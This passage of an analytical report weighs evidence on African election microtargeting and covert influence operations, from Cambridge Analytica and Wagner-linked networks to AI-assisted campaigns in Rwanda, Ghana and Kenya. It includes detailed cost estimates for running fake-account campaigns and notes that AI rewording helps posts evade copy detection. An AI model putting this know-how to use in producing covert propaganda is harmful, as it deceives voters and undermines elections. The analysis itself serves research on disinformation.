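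This is strong evidence of who built it, but the evidence of who paid is more circumstantial. Privacy International says that Harris Media was working for Kenyatta's re-election campaign, and that the first account to follow Uhuru for Us on Twitter belonged to Kenyatta's digital media strategist. The party's secretary-general said he knew nothing about The Real Raila. Business Daily's *Trump-linked media firm targeted Raila with attack adverts* reports that Harris Media has not publicly acknowledged any work in Kenya.

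Cambridge Analytica denied any connection with Harris Media or the two sites. Privacy International asked in *Further questions on Cambridge Analytica's involvement in the 2017 Kenyan Elections* (2018) whether Harris Media could have been a subcontractor, because Turnbull had talked on camera about working under other names. The question is fair, but the group offered no evidence that Harris Media was one.

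It is also unclear whether the attacks were targeted. Harris Media bought Google advertisements linked to search terms, so that someone looking up "Kenyan election date" could find an anti-Odinga video at the top of the results. These advertisements select people only by what they search for, so everyone who types the same words can get the same video. Academics reported in The Conversation in 2018 that they had set up several Facebook profiles with different backgrounds before the election, and that every profile received the same negative line about Odinga. Their test could have missed targeting, because dummy profiles have little history for an advertiser to work with and would not appear on a list of real voters' phone numbers that a campaign had uploaded. It is still the nearest thing to direct evidence on targeting in either country, and it found no sign that the messages were targeted.

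### Did any of it change the result?

No published study, and in particular no field experiment, isolates what SCL or Harris Media contributed.

Jonathan lost in 2015 and became the first Nigerian president voted out of office. The academics in The Conversation count this as a failure for the firm, and commercially it was. But Jonathan might have lost by more without the firm's work, so his defeat doesn't show that the work had no effect. The election is also a poor test of data-driven targeting, because the team had three weeks and went home early.

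Kenyatta's wins don't show that the targeting worked either. He had the advantages of office, an alliance of large ethnic groups and money to give away at funerals, churches and schools, which the same academics consider essential to winning votes in Kenya. According to African Arguments, government advertising made up 60 to 70% of the Kenyan media's advertising revenue, which encouraged journalists to censor themselves. The Supreme Court annulled the August 2017 result and Odinga boycotted the October rerun, so Kenyatta's final victory can't show whether voters were persuaded.

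The August margin, which Plaut puts at 1.4 million votes, also counts against a decisive effect, because 700,000 people would have had to switch sides to close it. About 5 million Kenyans were on Facebook that year, compared with more than 19 million registered voters, according to *In Kenya, Election Manipulation Is a Matter of Life and Death* (Nyabola 2018). If Facebook was the main route, the campaign would have had to win over one user in seven, even though many users already supported Kenyatta. Dunning and colleagues found average effects below one percentage point in their pooled trials. Frightening falsehoods may work better than the truthful information used in those trials, but the gap is very large.

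The firm's influence is harder to rule out in Kenya's 2013 election. Kenyatta avoided a run-off by only about 8,000 votes, so even a tiny effect could have mattered. But so could almost anything else his campaign did, and we have no evidence for estimating how much the firm contributed.

Sceptics also argue that the method offered Kenyan politicians little they didn't already have. In 2007, before Cambridge Analytica existed, Odinga's rivals circulated flyers showing his head on the body of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. *The big Cambridge Analytica lie in Kenya's 2013 and 2017 elections*, a column in Nation Africa, doubted that many people had chosen between the candidates after watching a video, and suggested that the firm was paid for persuading people to vote as they would have anyway.

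### Nyabola's reply

Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan political analyst, objected that secretive companies had made an already dangerous contest more hostile, using data that Kenyans had not knowingly given them. She criticized both sides for this, noting that Odinga's coalition had hired Aristotle, an American data firm. She did not claim that Cambridge Analytica had won the election for Kenyatta, and she thought that the small number of voters on social media might have spared Kenya something worse.

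The evidence that the campaign divided Kenyans is mixed. Nyabola describes an educated friend who feared that Odinga meant to massacre her ethnic group, entirely because of things she had seen online. Nyabola had seen none of them until she went looking. Targeted advertising could explain the difference, but so could having different friends and WhatsApp groups. Nothing links the advertisements to the deaths of more than 100 people in election violence, which Nyabola calls the most accessible measure of the campaign's impact. At least 33 people were killed in Nairobi after the August vote, most of them by police action, according to Human Rights Watch figures that Privacy International cites.

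Her case on secrecy is much stronger. A Texan company wrote attacks on a presidential candidate in the name of young Kenyans, and voters had no way of knowing the company was behind them. Kenyan law required bulk political text messages to name the party or candidate behind them, but had no clear equivalent for online advertisements.

Outsiders could find out worryingly little about Cambridge Analytica's data. Privacy International could not establish what the firm had collected about Kenyans or where it came from, and Kenya had no data protection law at the time. Researchers writing in The Conversation in 2019 examined 105 articles about the firm in four Kenyan and Nigerian newspapers, and none added details of its activities to what the international press had reported. Both countries introduced data protection rules in 2019.

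### What microtargeting needs

Microtargeting requires data on individuals, a model of what persuades them, different versions of the message, and a channel that delivers each version to the right person. The Kenyan and Nigerian campaigns had some of these, and generative AI lowers the cost of some much more than others.

| Component | What the campaigns had | What generative AI changes |
|---|---|---|
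| Data on individuals | Kenya: large surveys, and possibly access to the voter register. Nigeria: voter databases that consultants compiled from public and other sources | It can sort messy records and conduct cheap interviews, but it cannot supply a missing phone number or a voter's consent |
| Model of what moves them | Kenya: broad themes such as jobs and fear of violence, and a focus on the young. Nigeria: no model on record | It can suggest which arguments suit whom, but someone still has to check the guesses against real voters |
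| Message versions | Nigeria: 50 or 60 items. Kenya: the same attack for every test profile | Writing, translation and voice recording become very cheap |
| Channel | Search and social media advertisements, radio, newspapers, bulk texts, automated calls, WhatsApp | Very little, since platforms and phone companies still charge for delivery |

The surveys were less useful for reaching individuals than their size suggests. Fifty thousand interviews cover about one in 400 of Kenya's registered voters. They can describe young people in a particular county very well, but to predict the answers of someone who was not interviewed, the firm needs a second dataset that covers everyone, and a model that uses details such as name, age and polling station. In Kenya, name and place give a good idea of ethnicity, which already predicted most votes in 2013, so a model is worth paying for only if it reveals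 more than ethnicity does.

In 2017, Kenyans reported unsolicited WhatsApp messages from candidates that mentioned the recipient's constituency and polling station, which suggests that someone had matched phone numbers to the voter register. But the messages just asked for a vote. They were templates filled in with each voter's details, which software could produce long before generative AI.

AI saves campaigns the most money on writing different versions of a message, but they could already afford a fair number. Covering five kinds of voter in each of Kenya's 47 counties, in three languages, would take 705 texts. At a hypothetical $20 each, they would cost $14,100, or about 0.2% of the $6 million that the governing party reportedly paid Cambridge Analytica in 2017. If Kenyatta's campaign sent everyone the same attack, the cost of writing more versions is unlikely to be the reason.

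Paying people to write a separate text for each of 19 million voters would cost $380 million at $20 per text. A language model can do it for a tiny fraction of that, but experiments have mostly found that personalising AI-written messages makes them only a little more persuasive.

Sending messages to voters remains expensive. Nigerian candidates have paid up to 100 million naira for bulk texts and automated calls, according to Tactical Tech's *Personal Data and the Influence Industry in Nigerian Elections*. It describes campaigns for president and governor that mostly targeted voters by location, with different messages for different places.

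### Targeting since 2022

There is little sign that African parties have adopted AI-assisted microtargeting since 2022, and no well-documented case of a party using AI to write different messages to individual voters. Before Nigeria's 2023 election, ODI described an online contest involving popular influencers, "sponsored celebrities" and politicians' advisers. A paid celebrity sends the same message to a large audience at once.

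American campaigns, which have far more data and money, mostly used AI for drafting and logistics in 2024, so slow adoption in Africa would not be surprising. But private messages are hard for outsiders to observe, and a party that sent them would have little reason to say so. To detect targeting, researchers would need voters from different groups to share the messages they received.

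## Did the cost of content limit influence operations before AI?

Covert campaigns that send everyone the same message are much more common in Africa than microtargeting. If a shortage of content was holding their operators back, AI should now make a big difference to them. Leaked budgets and interviews with the people who do the work suggest that writing was already one of the cheapest parts of a campaign.

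*Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024), by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, has the broadest count of these campaigns. The centre, which is part of the US Defense Department, documented 189 campaigns in 39 countries, nearly four times as many as in 2022. It attributed almost 60% of the campaigns to foreign states, and 80 of them to Russia. West Africa had the most, with 72.

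The total is a poor measure of influence, because a short-lived hashtag and a network that ran for years could each count as one campaign. The centre calls it "surely an undercount", and some of the rise since 2022 may be due to more people looking for campaigns. The foreign share could be too high because platforms and Western researchers look hardest for foreign states. Party activists and influencers ran most operations in Nigeria, and foreign firms ran few, according to the think tank CDD West Africa.

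ChatGPT came out during the rise, but the centre puts more weight on the 300 million Africans who had joined social media in seven years. The Russian methods it describes needed little original writing. Operators paid influencers, reused old photographs and copied text from Russian state media.

### Prigozhin's networks

The centre links about half of the Russian campaigns directly to the Wagner Group, the mercenary company founded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. In October 2019 Facebook removed three networks connected to him, whose posts covered eight African countries. According to Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, the largest had 53 pages and about 475,000 followers, and had spent $77,000 on advertisements. Another, focused on Sudan, had 457,000 followers and had spent only $160 on them. Advertising was not the only way to build a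 following, although some of the followers may have been fake.

The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Evidence of Russia-Linked Influence Operations in Africa* counted 8,900 posts in October 2019 on the 73 pages it studied, or about four per page per day. If one person can post 30 times a day, ten people could have made all of these posts. Posting was easier because the Sudanese and Libyan pages often shared stories from existing news agencies.

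Prigozhin died in August 2023, and Russia's foreign intelligence service took over his influence network, which its staff call the Company. Someone later leaked 1,431 pages of its internal documents to The Continent, an African newspaper. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon, Layan and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) reports that the Company had 98 operatives by May 2024 and a ten-month budget of about $7.3 million for Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. It often spent more than $300,000 a month to get articles published, about two-fifths of its average monthly budget. In August 2024 it placed 516 articles for $340,000, or about $660 each, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Anatomy of deception* (2026).

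Writing an article can cost far less than that. The Russians paid Ephrem Yalike, a journalist in the Central African Republic, $50 an article, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. If writing accounted for $50 of the $660, getting it for free would have let the Company place about 560 articles that month instead of 516, a gain of 8%. Yalike worked in one of the world's poorest countries, so the true cost of writing may be higher. At $200 an article, the gain would be a little over 40%.

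AI might save the Company more on office work. It had a translation desk, and 34 of its specialists spent their time monitoring 15 countries.

The Company's reports are a poor guide to its effects, because staff praised their successes and left out their failures. Before South Africa's 2024 election, it budgeted $118,000 for "special projects", including smears against the Democratic Alliance (DA), then the main opposition party. It reported that one campaign reached 3.6 million people. *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026) reports that the analysts Murmur Intelligence found only 214 posts when they examined another campaign, called "DA Racists".

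The Company had more success in Namibia with a forged letter claiming that Britain was funding an opposition party in return for oil benefits. Britain's envoy denied the claim in a national newspaper, which puts the letter in at least category 4 of the Breakout Scale. The ruling party's candidate won with 58% of the vote, but nobody has measured whether the letter contributed.

In Madagascar in 2018, the Russians first backed the sitting president, then found that his support was no higher than 8%. They switched to Andry Rajoelina, and when he won, they claimed to have changed the result. But they could have ended up on the winning side just by switching to a stronger candidate.

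### Archimedes Group and Team Jorge

Two Israeli groups sold similar services. In May 2019 Facebook removed 265 accounts, pages, groups and events, some of which it linked to a company called Archimedes Group. The network targeted Nigeria, Senegal, Togo, Angola, Niger and Tunisia, as well as countries outside Africa. *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (Gleicher, 2019) reports that it had 2.8 million followers and had spent $812,000 on advertisements in a little over six years. The strongest response came from outside Africa, in Malaysia, according to Atlantic Council researchers cited in CKPG Today's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections*.

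The Tunisian pages show that an influence operation may need little content. Journalists at Inkyfada found 359 posts with more than a million likes, comments and shares in total, and 36 videos with nearly 8 million views. One person writing ten posts a day could produce 359 in just over a month. Inkyfada concluded from the unusually high engagement that the operators had paid to promote much of the material. It is unknown whether the material changed any Tunisian's opinion.

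Team Jorge was more secretive and much more expensive. In 2022 its leader, Tal Hanan, pitched to undercover journalists posing as agents for a client who wanted to delay an African election. He quoted €15 million for a presidential campaign and at least €6 million for their two-month job, according to OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*. He claimed to have at least 100 employees and to have worked on 33 presidential campaigns, two-thirds of them in Africa, succeeding in 27 of the 33. The Africa Center's figure of more than 20 African elections may come from this claim, since two-thirds of 33 is 22.

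Reporters confirmed some of what Hanan said. They found over 1,700 Twitter accounts, connected to 21 campaigns around the world, that had produced tens of thousands of tweets. Hanan also opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, digital strategist to the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto, and sent a message from it, which the recipient confirmed receiving. Ruto won a few weeks later, but there is no definitive proof that Team Jorge tried to manipulate that election (Andrzejewski, 2023, *Team Jorge*).

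Hanan already had a text generator that wrote ten hostile tweets about Chad's government in 12 seconds. He still wanted to be paid millions, because he was mainly selling hacked messages, forged evidence and more than 30,000 fake profiles.

### Influencers for hire in Kenya and Nigeria

Domestic politicians can get posts much more cheaply. In 2021 two Kenyan researchers, Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo, investigated attacks on judges, journalists and activists who stood in the way of a government-backed plan to change the constitution. Mozilla Foundation's *Inside the shadowy world of disinformation for hire in Kenya* reports that they found 11 campaigns, with more than 23,000 tweets from 3,700 accounts. Anonymous organisers sent money, content and instructions through WhatsApp groups. One influencer told the researchers that the pay was roughly $10 to $15 a day for taking part in three campaigns.

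The organisers mainly wanted their hashtags to appear in Twitter's list of trending topics, and eight of the 11 campaigns succeeded. An average campaign involved about 340 accounts and would have cost between $1,100 and $1,700 at those rates, if one paid person ran each account. A Kenyan agency charged $3,500 a day to put a topic in the list as an advertisement, according to the BBC's *Kenyan influencers paid to take 'guerrilla warfare' online*.

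Rates do not seem to have changed much since. A man who runs paid campaigns on X (formerly Twitter) told researchers that his network of about 20 people earned $190 to $390 a day for promoting pro-government messages during the 2024 and 2025 protests, according to Amnesty International's *Authorities weaponized social media and digital tools to suppress Gen Z protests* (2025). It is unclear whether that was for each person or the whole team, but the team is more plausible, because it works out at $10 to $20 each. In 2022 another Kenyan strategist, with 70 influencers, charged from $430 a day, according to Ujasusi's *Election influencers for hire*.

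People with more skill or a larger following earn much more. In an article by the news agency AFP, republished by EMEA Tribune as *'Hashtags for hire'*, bloggers on Kenya's two main presidential campaigns of 2022 said they made about $1,000 to $2,000 a month. In the BBC's *Nigeria elections 2023*, a politician said her party had paid one influencer up to 20 million naira ($45,000) for "delivering a result". Nigerian parties based pay on follower count and sometimes gave influencers pre-written tweets.

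All Nigerian parties together spent 28.8 million naira on Facebook and Instagram ads between January and mid-March 2023, according to TechCabal's *From hashtags to ballots* (2023). That is about $65,000 at the BBC's exchange rate, not much more than the largest payment to a single influencer.

### What 10,000 posts cost

The Mozilla figures suggest that tweets cost roughly 54 to 80 cents each when people did the work. The 3,700 accounts posted about 6.2 tweets each, so 10,000 tweets would take about 1,600 accounts. Taking part in one campaign paid a third of the daily rate, or $3.33 to $5, which brings the total to between $5,400 and $8,000. The true cost would be lower if some people ran several accounts or posted for free, and higher if the same accounts took part in several campaigns.

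An AI model could write the same number of posts for a few dollars. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. A short post is about 60 tokens, so 10,000 posts would take 600,000 tokens and cost $9 at an assumed price of $15 per million. Instructions and discarded drafts might raise that to $90. Checking each post for ten seconds would take a person about 28 hours, adding roughly $50 at a wage of $15 a day. The total would be about $140, a saving of more than 97%.

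That comparison overstates AI's advantage, because the organisers had already written much of the text and the Kenyan influencers were paid mainly for their accounts and for posting at the right moment. During the later protests, pro-government networks repeatedly posted identical messages. If an organiser wants 100 original tweets posted 100 times each, a writer on $15 a day could draft them in two days for $30. AI would save that $30, but the organiser would still have to pay the influencers $5,400 to $8,000.

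AI saves more money if it runs fake accounts that replace the influencers. OCCRP reports that phone verification costs 50 cents or less per account, so verifying 1,600 new accounts would cost up to $800. That brings the total to about $940, not counting the cost of disguising where the accounts connect from. But new accounts start with no followers, and the platform may delete them. A saving of several thousand dollars might matter to a small activist group, but it would hardly matter to a presidential campaign or to a client who can pay Team Jorge €6 million.

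The Company paid influencers in South Africa an average of $150 for each post on X against the DA, roughly 190 to 280 times the Kenyan rate. Presumably it paid most of the difference for their larger followings, since the posts were not that much harder to write.

| Cost that remains | Documented price |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Up to 50 cents for each phone verification (OCCRP) |
| Followers | About $150 a post in South Africa (Layan and Peruchon); up to $45,000 for one influencer in Nigeria (BBC) |
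| Local knowledge and contacts | $1,200 a month for a go-between with South African influencers and news sites (Layan and Peruchon) |
| Payments to editors and journalists | $250 to $700 an article (leaked Russian documents) |
| Advertising | $3,500 a day for a promoted trend in Kenya (BBC) |

The price per article comes from Africa Confidential. Cheaper text doesn't lower any of these prices and could raise some, because operators with more to publish would compete for the same editors and influencers. Kenya's list of trending topics also stays the same length no matter how much people post.

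AI does help operators vary their wording. Thousands of differently worded posts look more like public opinion than thousands of copies do, and they are harder to detect. Hiring people to write them would have been expensive, so AI gives operators an advantage, though its value depends on whether anyone was checking for copies.

### Foreign operators and local languages

Unlike a Kenyan party, a team in Saint Petersburg doesn't have plenty of people who can write a convincing insult in Swahili, English or Sheng, the slang of Nairobi. In its South African work, the Company made mistakes in English that any current AI model would have corrected in seconds. Its operatives forged an internal DA letter that the party's Helen Zille called "so badly written that it is actually an insult". They also ordered mugs with the slogan "There is only one race on the race", which were meant to make the DA's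 leader look racist.

Better English might not have rescued the campaign, since the fake letter in Namibia spread much further, possibly more because of its story than its style. Foreign operators with money could also already hire local people. Forbidden Stories' *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* describes the Company recruiting journalists and public figures and infiltrating activist groups. A $7 million operation can afford local journalists who charge $50 an article, so it can produce local content without AI. AI should add more for a small group with no local contacts, which might otherwise produce almost none, and for an operator who wants to reach speakers of many languages at once.

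AI's greater benefit to foreign operators may be secrecy. Anyone they hire locally can reveal what they are doing. Yalike fled the Central African Republic after his Russian employers threatened his life, and then told journalists how the operation worked. Operatives abroad also risk prison. Chad arrested two in September 2024, and Angola arrested another two in August 2025. If operators can use AI to write and translate from Saint Petersburg, fewer people need to know about an operation or travel for it.

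Some of the work in an influence operation still has to be done locally, and a radio station still needs a transmitter and listeners when AI replaces a writer. The Company ran opinion polls, paid for demonstrations and organised a rally in Mali that, by its own count, drew more than 1,000 people. In May 2024 it also set aside nearly $100,000, partly to run Lengo Songo, a radio station in the Central African Republic. By 2026 an operator there was using AI to write stories for the station, according to YAC News' *Russian networks and Israeli contractors spread disinformation across Africa* (2026).

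### What is known about audiences

The Mozilla researchers found little evidence that the Kenyan campaigns changed opinions about the constitutional plan, though the campaigns did drive some activists off Twitter. The campaigns were apparently meant to save the plan by discrediting the judges, but the courts still blocked it.

A randomised experiment could show whether such posts persuade anyone. One began in Kenya on 30 July 2026. Arbuzova, Olofsgård and Perrotta Berlin (2026) describe its plan in *Russian Disinformation in Kenya* and say that no earlier experiment has examined how young Kenyans respond to Russian disinformation.

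About 5,000 people aged 18 to 40 in Nairobi and other towns take part on their own phones. Everyone reads two social media posts. One questions why Western companies sell genetically modified crops in Kenya, and the other imitates the advertisements that have lured Kenyans into the Russian army. Participants rate how professionally each post is written, which makes them read carefully without revealing the study's purpose.

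A control group of 1,000 then goes straight to the questions. The other 4,000 first get one of eight versions of a warning about disinformation, with about 500 people per version. The versions differ in their source (the European Union or a Kenyan fact-checking group), the culprit (Russia or an unnamed foreign power) and the format (a radio announcement or a social media post). The main outcome is whether people say they would share each post. The researchers also ask how suspicious the posts seem and what participants think of statements about China, NATO and Europe.

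The comparison between warned and unwarned participants should reliably detect a difference of about five percentage points in willingness to share. It can't measure how persuasive the posts are, because every participant sees both of them, and it doesn't compare AI-written posts with human-written ones. The same survey could have measured the effect of the propaganda by adding a group that reads unrelated posts, and the uplift from AI by adding another that reads AI-written versions.

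Arbuzova and colleagues planned to finish their trial on 15 September 2026. Its registry entry, last updated on 27 August, lists it as ongoing and gives no results.

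## What have influence operations using AI achieved?

Since 2024, researchers and AI companies have exposed several influence operations that used generative AI to target African audiences. Most published a lot but got very little response. The clearest success was a Russian operation that placed articles by an invented scholar in established African news outlets, as pro-Russian propagandists had already done before ChatGPT existed.

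Outside researchers and AI companies find these operations in different ways. Researchers look for suspicious patterns in public posts and infer from the wording, or from the operators' mistakes, that AI wrote them. AI companies can read what a customer typed and what the model produced, then search the internet for the same words. Their evidence of AI use is therefore stronger, but each company sees only its own customers and has a commercial interest in showing that it stops misuse early.

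### Rwanda: 650,000 messages

In late May 2024, Forbidden Stories and other news organisations published "Rwanda Classified", an investigation into the suspicious death of the journalist John Williams Ntwali and the government's efforts to silence critics. Accounts on X then flooded discussion of the investigation with support for President Paul Kagame. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described these accounts as a coordinated network that used AI to promote Kagame and his party, the Rwandan Patriotic Front.

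The three researchers, from Clemson University in the United States, identified at least 464 accounts and more than 650,000 messages, or about 1,400 messages per account. Many of the accounts had been active since January. Over five months, that average is roughly nine messages a day.

Older networks usually exposed themselves by posting the same text from many accounts. The Rwandan accounts rarely did this because ChatGPT reworded their messages, as Morgan Wack explains in The Conversation's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024). But the operators carelessly left their instructions to ChatGPT in some posts. The reworded posts also resembled each other, since there are only so many ways to say one thing in a sentence or two. Searching for exact copies would have missed most of these posts, but anyone who read a few hundred would have noticed the resemblance.

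Before the presidential election of 15 July, several accounts switched to campaign hashtags such as #ToraKagame2024 ("vote Kagame"). OpenAI followed up the Clemson findings by banning the ChatGPT accounts that were writing the posts, mostly in English but also in French and Kinyarwanda. According to OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), none of the posts the company found online had more than nine replies, likes or shares, and many had none. OpenAI put the number of tweets at thousands or more, which could be a small fraction of Clemson's 650,000, so some of the others may have drawn more engagement.

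Some of the network's hashtags reached the top ten trends on X in Rwanda. Many other people were using the same hashtags, so it is unclear whether the network caused them to trend. Paid Kenyans had also got eight of 11 hashtags trending in 2021 without AI.

The network had few votes to win because Kagame had taken over 98% of the vote in 2017 and the authorities had driven opposition candidates out of the race. Wack expected the posts to serve as evidence of the president's popularity. The network also apparently aimed to discredit the journalists behind the "Rwanda Classified" investigation and bury their findings. According to Hervada's *Rwanda Classified* (2025), the network's 464 accounts posted 44% of the #RwandaClassified tweets in the days after publication. Someone who followed the hashtag to read about the investigation would have found nearly half the posts coming from the network,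 even if nobody had liked them. Nobody has measured whether fewer people learned of the findings as a result. Identical copies of a post could have filled the hashtag just as well if X had left them up.

The operation continued after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. The operators opened new ones, which OpenAI also banned, but in early 2025 the network became more active again and was still using AI. By then it was mostly posting about the war in eastern Congo, where Rwandan troops were backing the M23 rebels. One account posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes, and another shared AI-generated pictures of the South African and Congolese presidents on top of piles of minerals. Samuel Baker Byansi, an exiled Rwandan journalist whom such accounts have attacked daily for years, told Hervada that he and his wife now laugh about it.

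### Ghana: two operations for one candidate

Ghana's election of 7 December 2024 was competitive, so persuasion could have won votes. At least two covert operations used ChatGPT to support Vice-President Mahamudu Bawumia of the governing New Patriotic Party against former president John Mahama.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found the first. Dimitriadis, in *Ghana Becomes the Latest Nation Targeted With AI-generated Election Misinformation*, reported 171 fake accounts posting praise for the party and insults about Mahama on X. The accounts had been active since February and often posted ten or more times a day. Most of their likes and reposts came from each other, according to Rest of World's *Phony X accounts are meddling in Ghana's election* (2024). NewsGuard told X about the accounts, but by the time the article appeared, X had suspended only two and restricted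 two more.

Dimitriadis said the network had added nothing new to Ghanaian politics, because its hashtags and arguments were already popular. He also thought its impact would be very hard to isolate, since thousands of other accounts promoted the same hashtags every day.

OpenAI found the second operation, a supposed youth initiative called "Empowering Ghana", and connected it to DigitSol, a company with offices in the United Arab Emirates and Ghana. The operators used ChatGPT to write articles for a website, posts for its social media pages, and comments praising those posts. They often asked for 30 comments at a time and published the whole set from a single account.

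Many of the initiative's Instagram posts had 30 to 32 comments, all in favour of Bawumia. OpenAI's *Covert influence operation* (2025) concludes that real people had probably written at most two of them. The Instagram page had about 900,000 followers, but 54% of them also followed one account about Australian legislation. Half a million people are unlikely to have taken an interest in both subjects independently, so most of those followers were probably fake. On X the initiative had 1,535 followers, and a typical tweet got between a few and a few dozen likes or replies. No mainstream outlet seems to have picked up its content, and OpenAI put it in Category 2 of the Breakout Scale.

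The fake comments could have been meant for the client as much as for voters, because a company that sells engagement has a reason to make its work look popular. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts before the election, but the pages kept publishing until the day after it, so the operators must have had another AI model, people who could write, or text already prepared.

No public evidence connects the two operations, although both used the same tool to support the same candidate. NewsGuard did not name an operator, and OpenAI did not mention the 171 accounts when it described DigitSol. Their methods also differed. The accounts NewsGuard found posted at regular intervals to promote party hashtags, while DigitSol's commenters mainly replied to DigitSol's own pages. One client could have hired both, but for now it is safer to count them separately.

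Bawumia lost, and neither operation shows any sign of having reached many Ghanaians.

### Kenya: AI pictures and copied text

In June 2024 Kenyans began large protests against a bill to raise taxes. A network of X accounts responded with more than a dozen hashtags that defended the bill, praised President William Ruto or attacked the protesters. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) found that some of the pictures were probably AI-generated. Several showed protesters waving Russian flags, to suggest that Russia was paying them. Others showed same-sex couples kissing at demonstrations, to suggest that gay activists had taken over the movement. Some accounts also had AI-generated profile photos, at least two of which were copied from public websites.

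The network made much less effort with its text. Seven accounts posted the same thread, word for word, within three minutes. ChatGPT had been available for a year and a half and could have produced seven different versions in seconds. The organisers evidently didn't think posting copies would do them much harm.

At least 29 of the accounts appeared to work for or use Twiva, a marketing platform that connects businesses with paid influencers. Twiva did not answer DFRLab's questions. If the connection is real, the operation was part of Kenya's established trade in paid posts, with AI illustrations added.

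The campaign attracted little support. Its hashtags usually peaked on the first day and collapsed by the third. On 28 June, #RutoOurPresident got just over 2,500 engagements in four and a half hours from about 450 accounts, many of which posted it repeatedly. The protesters' hashtags got millions of engagements and views. Ruto withdrew the bill, and the protests continued.

### "Stop News" and "Fish Food"

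The Russian operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" appears to be the work of a marketing company, which also used ChatGPT to write advertisements for unlicensed gambling sites. The operation targeted French-speaking Africa with a website called Newstop Africa and short videos praising Russia, some with an AI-generated newsreader. The operators typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text, asked for a video script, and had ChatGPT translate the script into French. One caption had a basic French mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so it seems nobody who knew French well checked the finished video.

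Without AI, these operators might not have made any French videos, but few people watched the ones they made. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reports that the main X account had 172 followers and never got more than four retweets on a post. The YouTube and TikTok channels had about 1,900 followers each, and fifty YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views. Before AI, the Archimedes pages in Tunisia had averaged more than 200,000 views per video, probably because the operators paid to promote them. Platforms count views differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 times.

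Even professional investigators can easily overestimate an influence operation's success. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category 3, mainly because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its content. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category 2.

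OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to a natural experiment in its "Fish Food" case, which concerns Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. A user asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one of them. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote both tweets in response to the same prompt, so the difference in views almost certainly came from the accounts. This was a single batch, and the tweets were not identical, but only an extraordinary difference in wording could explain a ratio of more than 2,600 to one.

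The same user asked ChatGPT for help with business proposals for Africa. One described an election interference team that would recruit local agents and stage large events. Others covered an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo and options for Madagascar, including ways to inflame protests. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the plans, so they may never have gone beyond proposals. The operation's rating, at the top of Category 3, reflects Rybar's overall reach on social media and is weak evidence of its influence in Africa.

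ChatGPT translated and edited documents for the African plans. This could make a small team more efficient, but the team would still have had to organise and pay for the agents and events that the plans depended on.

### An invented scholar in real newspapers

Manuel Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway and worked for a think tank. His articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database has any record of him, and his photograph matches one on a Saint Petersburg law student's profile. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote at least some of his work and sometimes pasted in a manager's corrections, written in Russian. OpenAI, following a lead from Meta, named the operation "No Bell" after an article that proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize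 to annoy Donald Trump's team.

Code for Africa, an organisation of data journalists and investigators, traced 42 of the articles. They had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight African countries, according to Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026). Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, had also published Godsin's articles and removed them when Code for Africa contacted it. ADF Magazine gives slightly lower totals of 38 articles and 73 publications from the same investigation.

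Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with one South African company, Independent Media. Thirteen of the 27 websites had already turned up in investigations of foreign manipulation, and nine of those were actively pro-Russian. Much of Godsin's exposure therefore came from outlets that were already receptive. But his articles also appeared on sites that readers would consider neutral. Microsoft's news portal MSN carried at least nine of them through its arrangement with Independent Media. The site The South African labelled one as partner content and promised tighter control over paid material after Godsin was exposed, which suggests that somebody had paid for the article.

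One article claimed that the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. Two newspapers printed it in September 2025, and one of them, the Sunday Independent, retracted it eight days later. By then, a YouTube channel with nearly two million subscribers had made a video about it, and someone had shared the video on Nairaland, a Nigerian forum with 3.3 million members. It is not known how many members saw it.

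The operation did badly on social media. Its most popular known Facebook page had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 4 only because of the news sites. In the same report, OpenAI gave an unrelated operation in Argentina the same rating for the same reason.

Invented writers were getting articles into African media almost two years before ChatGPT was released. A supposed military expert called Dongobada started publishing pro-Russian articles in February 2021, according to Al Jazeera's *The 'ghost reporters' writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*. He was one of more than 15 such writers, who together published at least 200 articles in 12 countries. CJID's *Beyond Bots* describes middlemen who offered finished articles to outlets that were short of money. Some of the later articles could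 have been written with AI.

An even closer comparison is Jamie Roz, a non-existent journalist whose articles appeared 75 times across Independent Media's own titles, according to a September 2022 report by Code for Africa. Godsin's total was 77. Roz's articles were easier to get published because they defended the group's owners, but they show that a fake byline didn't need AI to get past the editors.

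AI probably helped the operation mainly by letting it produce dozens of articles without hiring as many writers. Better writing does not seem to be why Godsin got published. The user asked ChatGPT to avoid the long dashes that readers associate with AI, and someone removed them from one article. This garbled a sentence, but a Ghanaian site published the article anyway.

### Later cases

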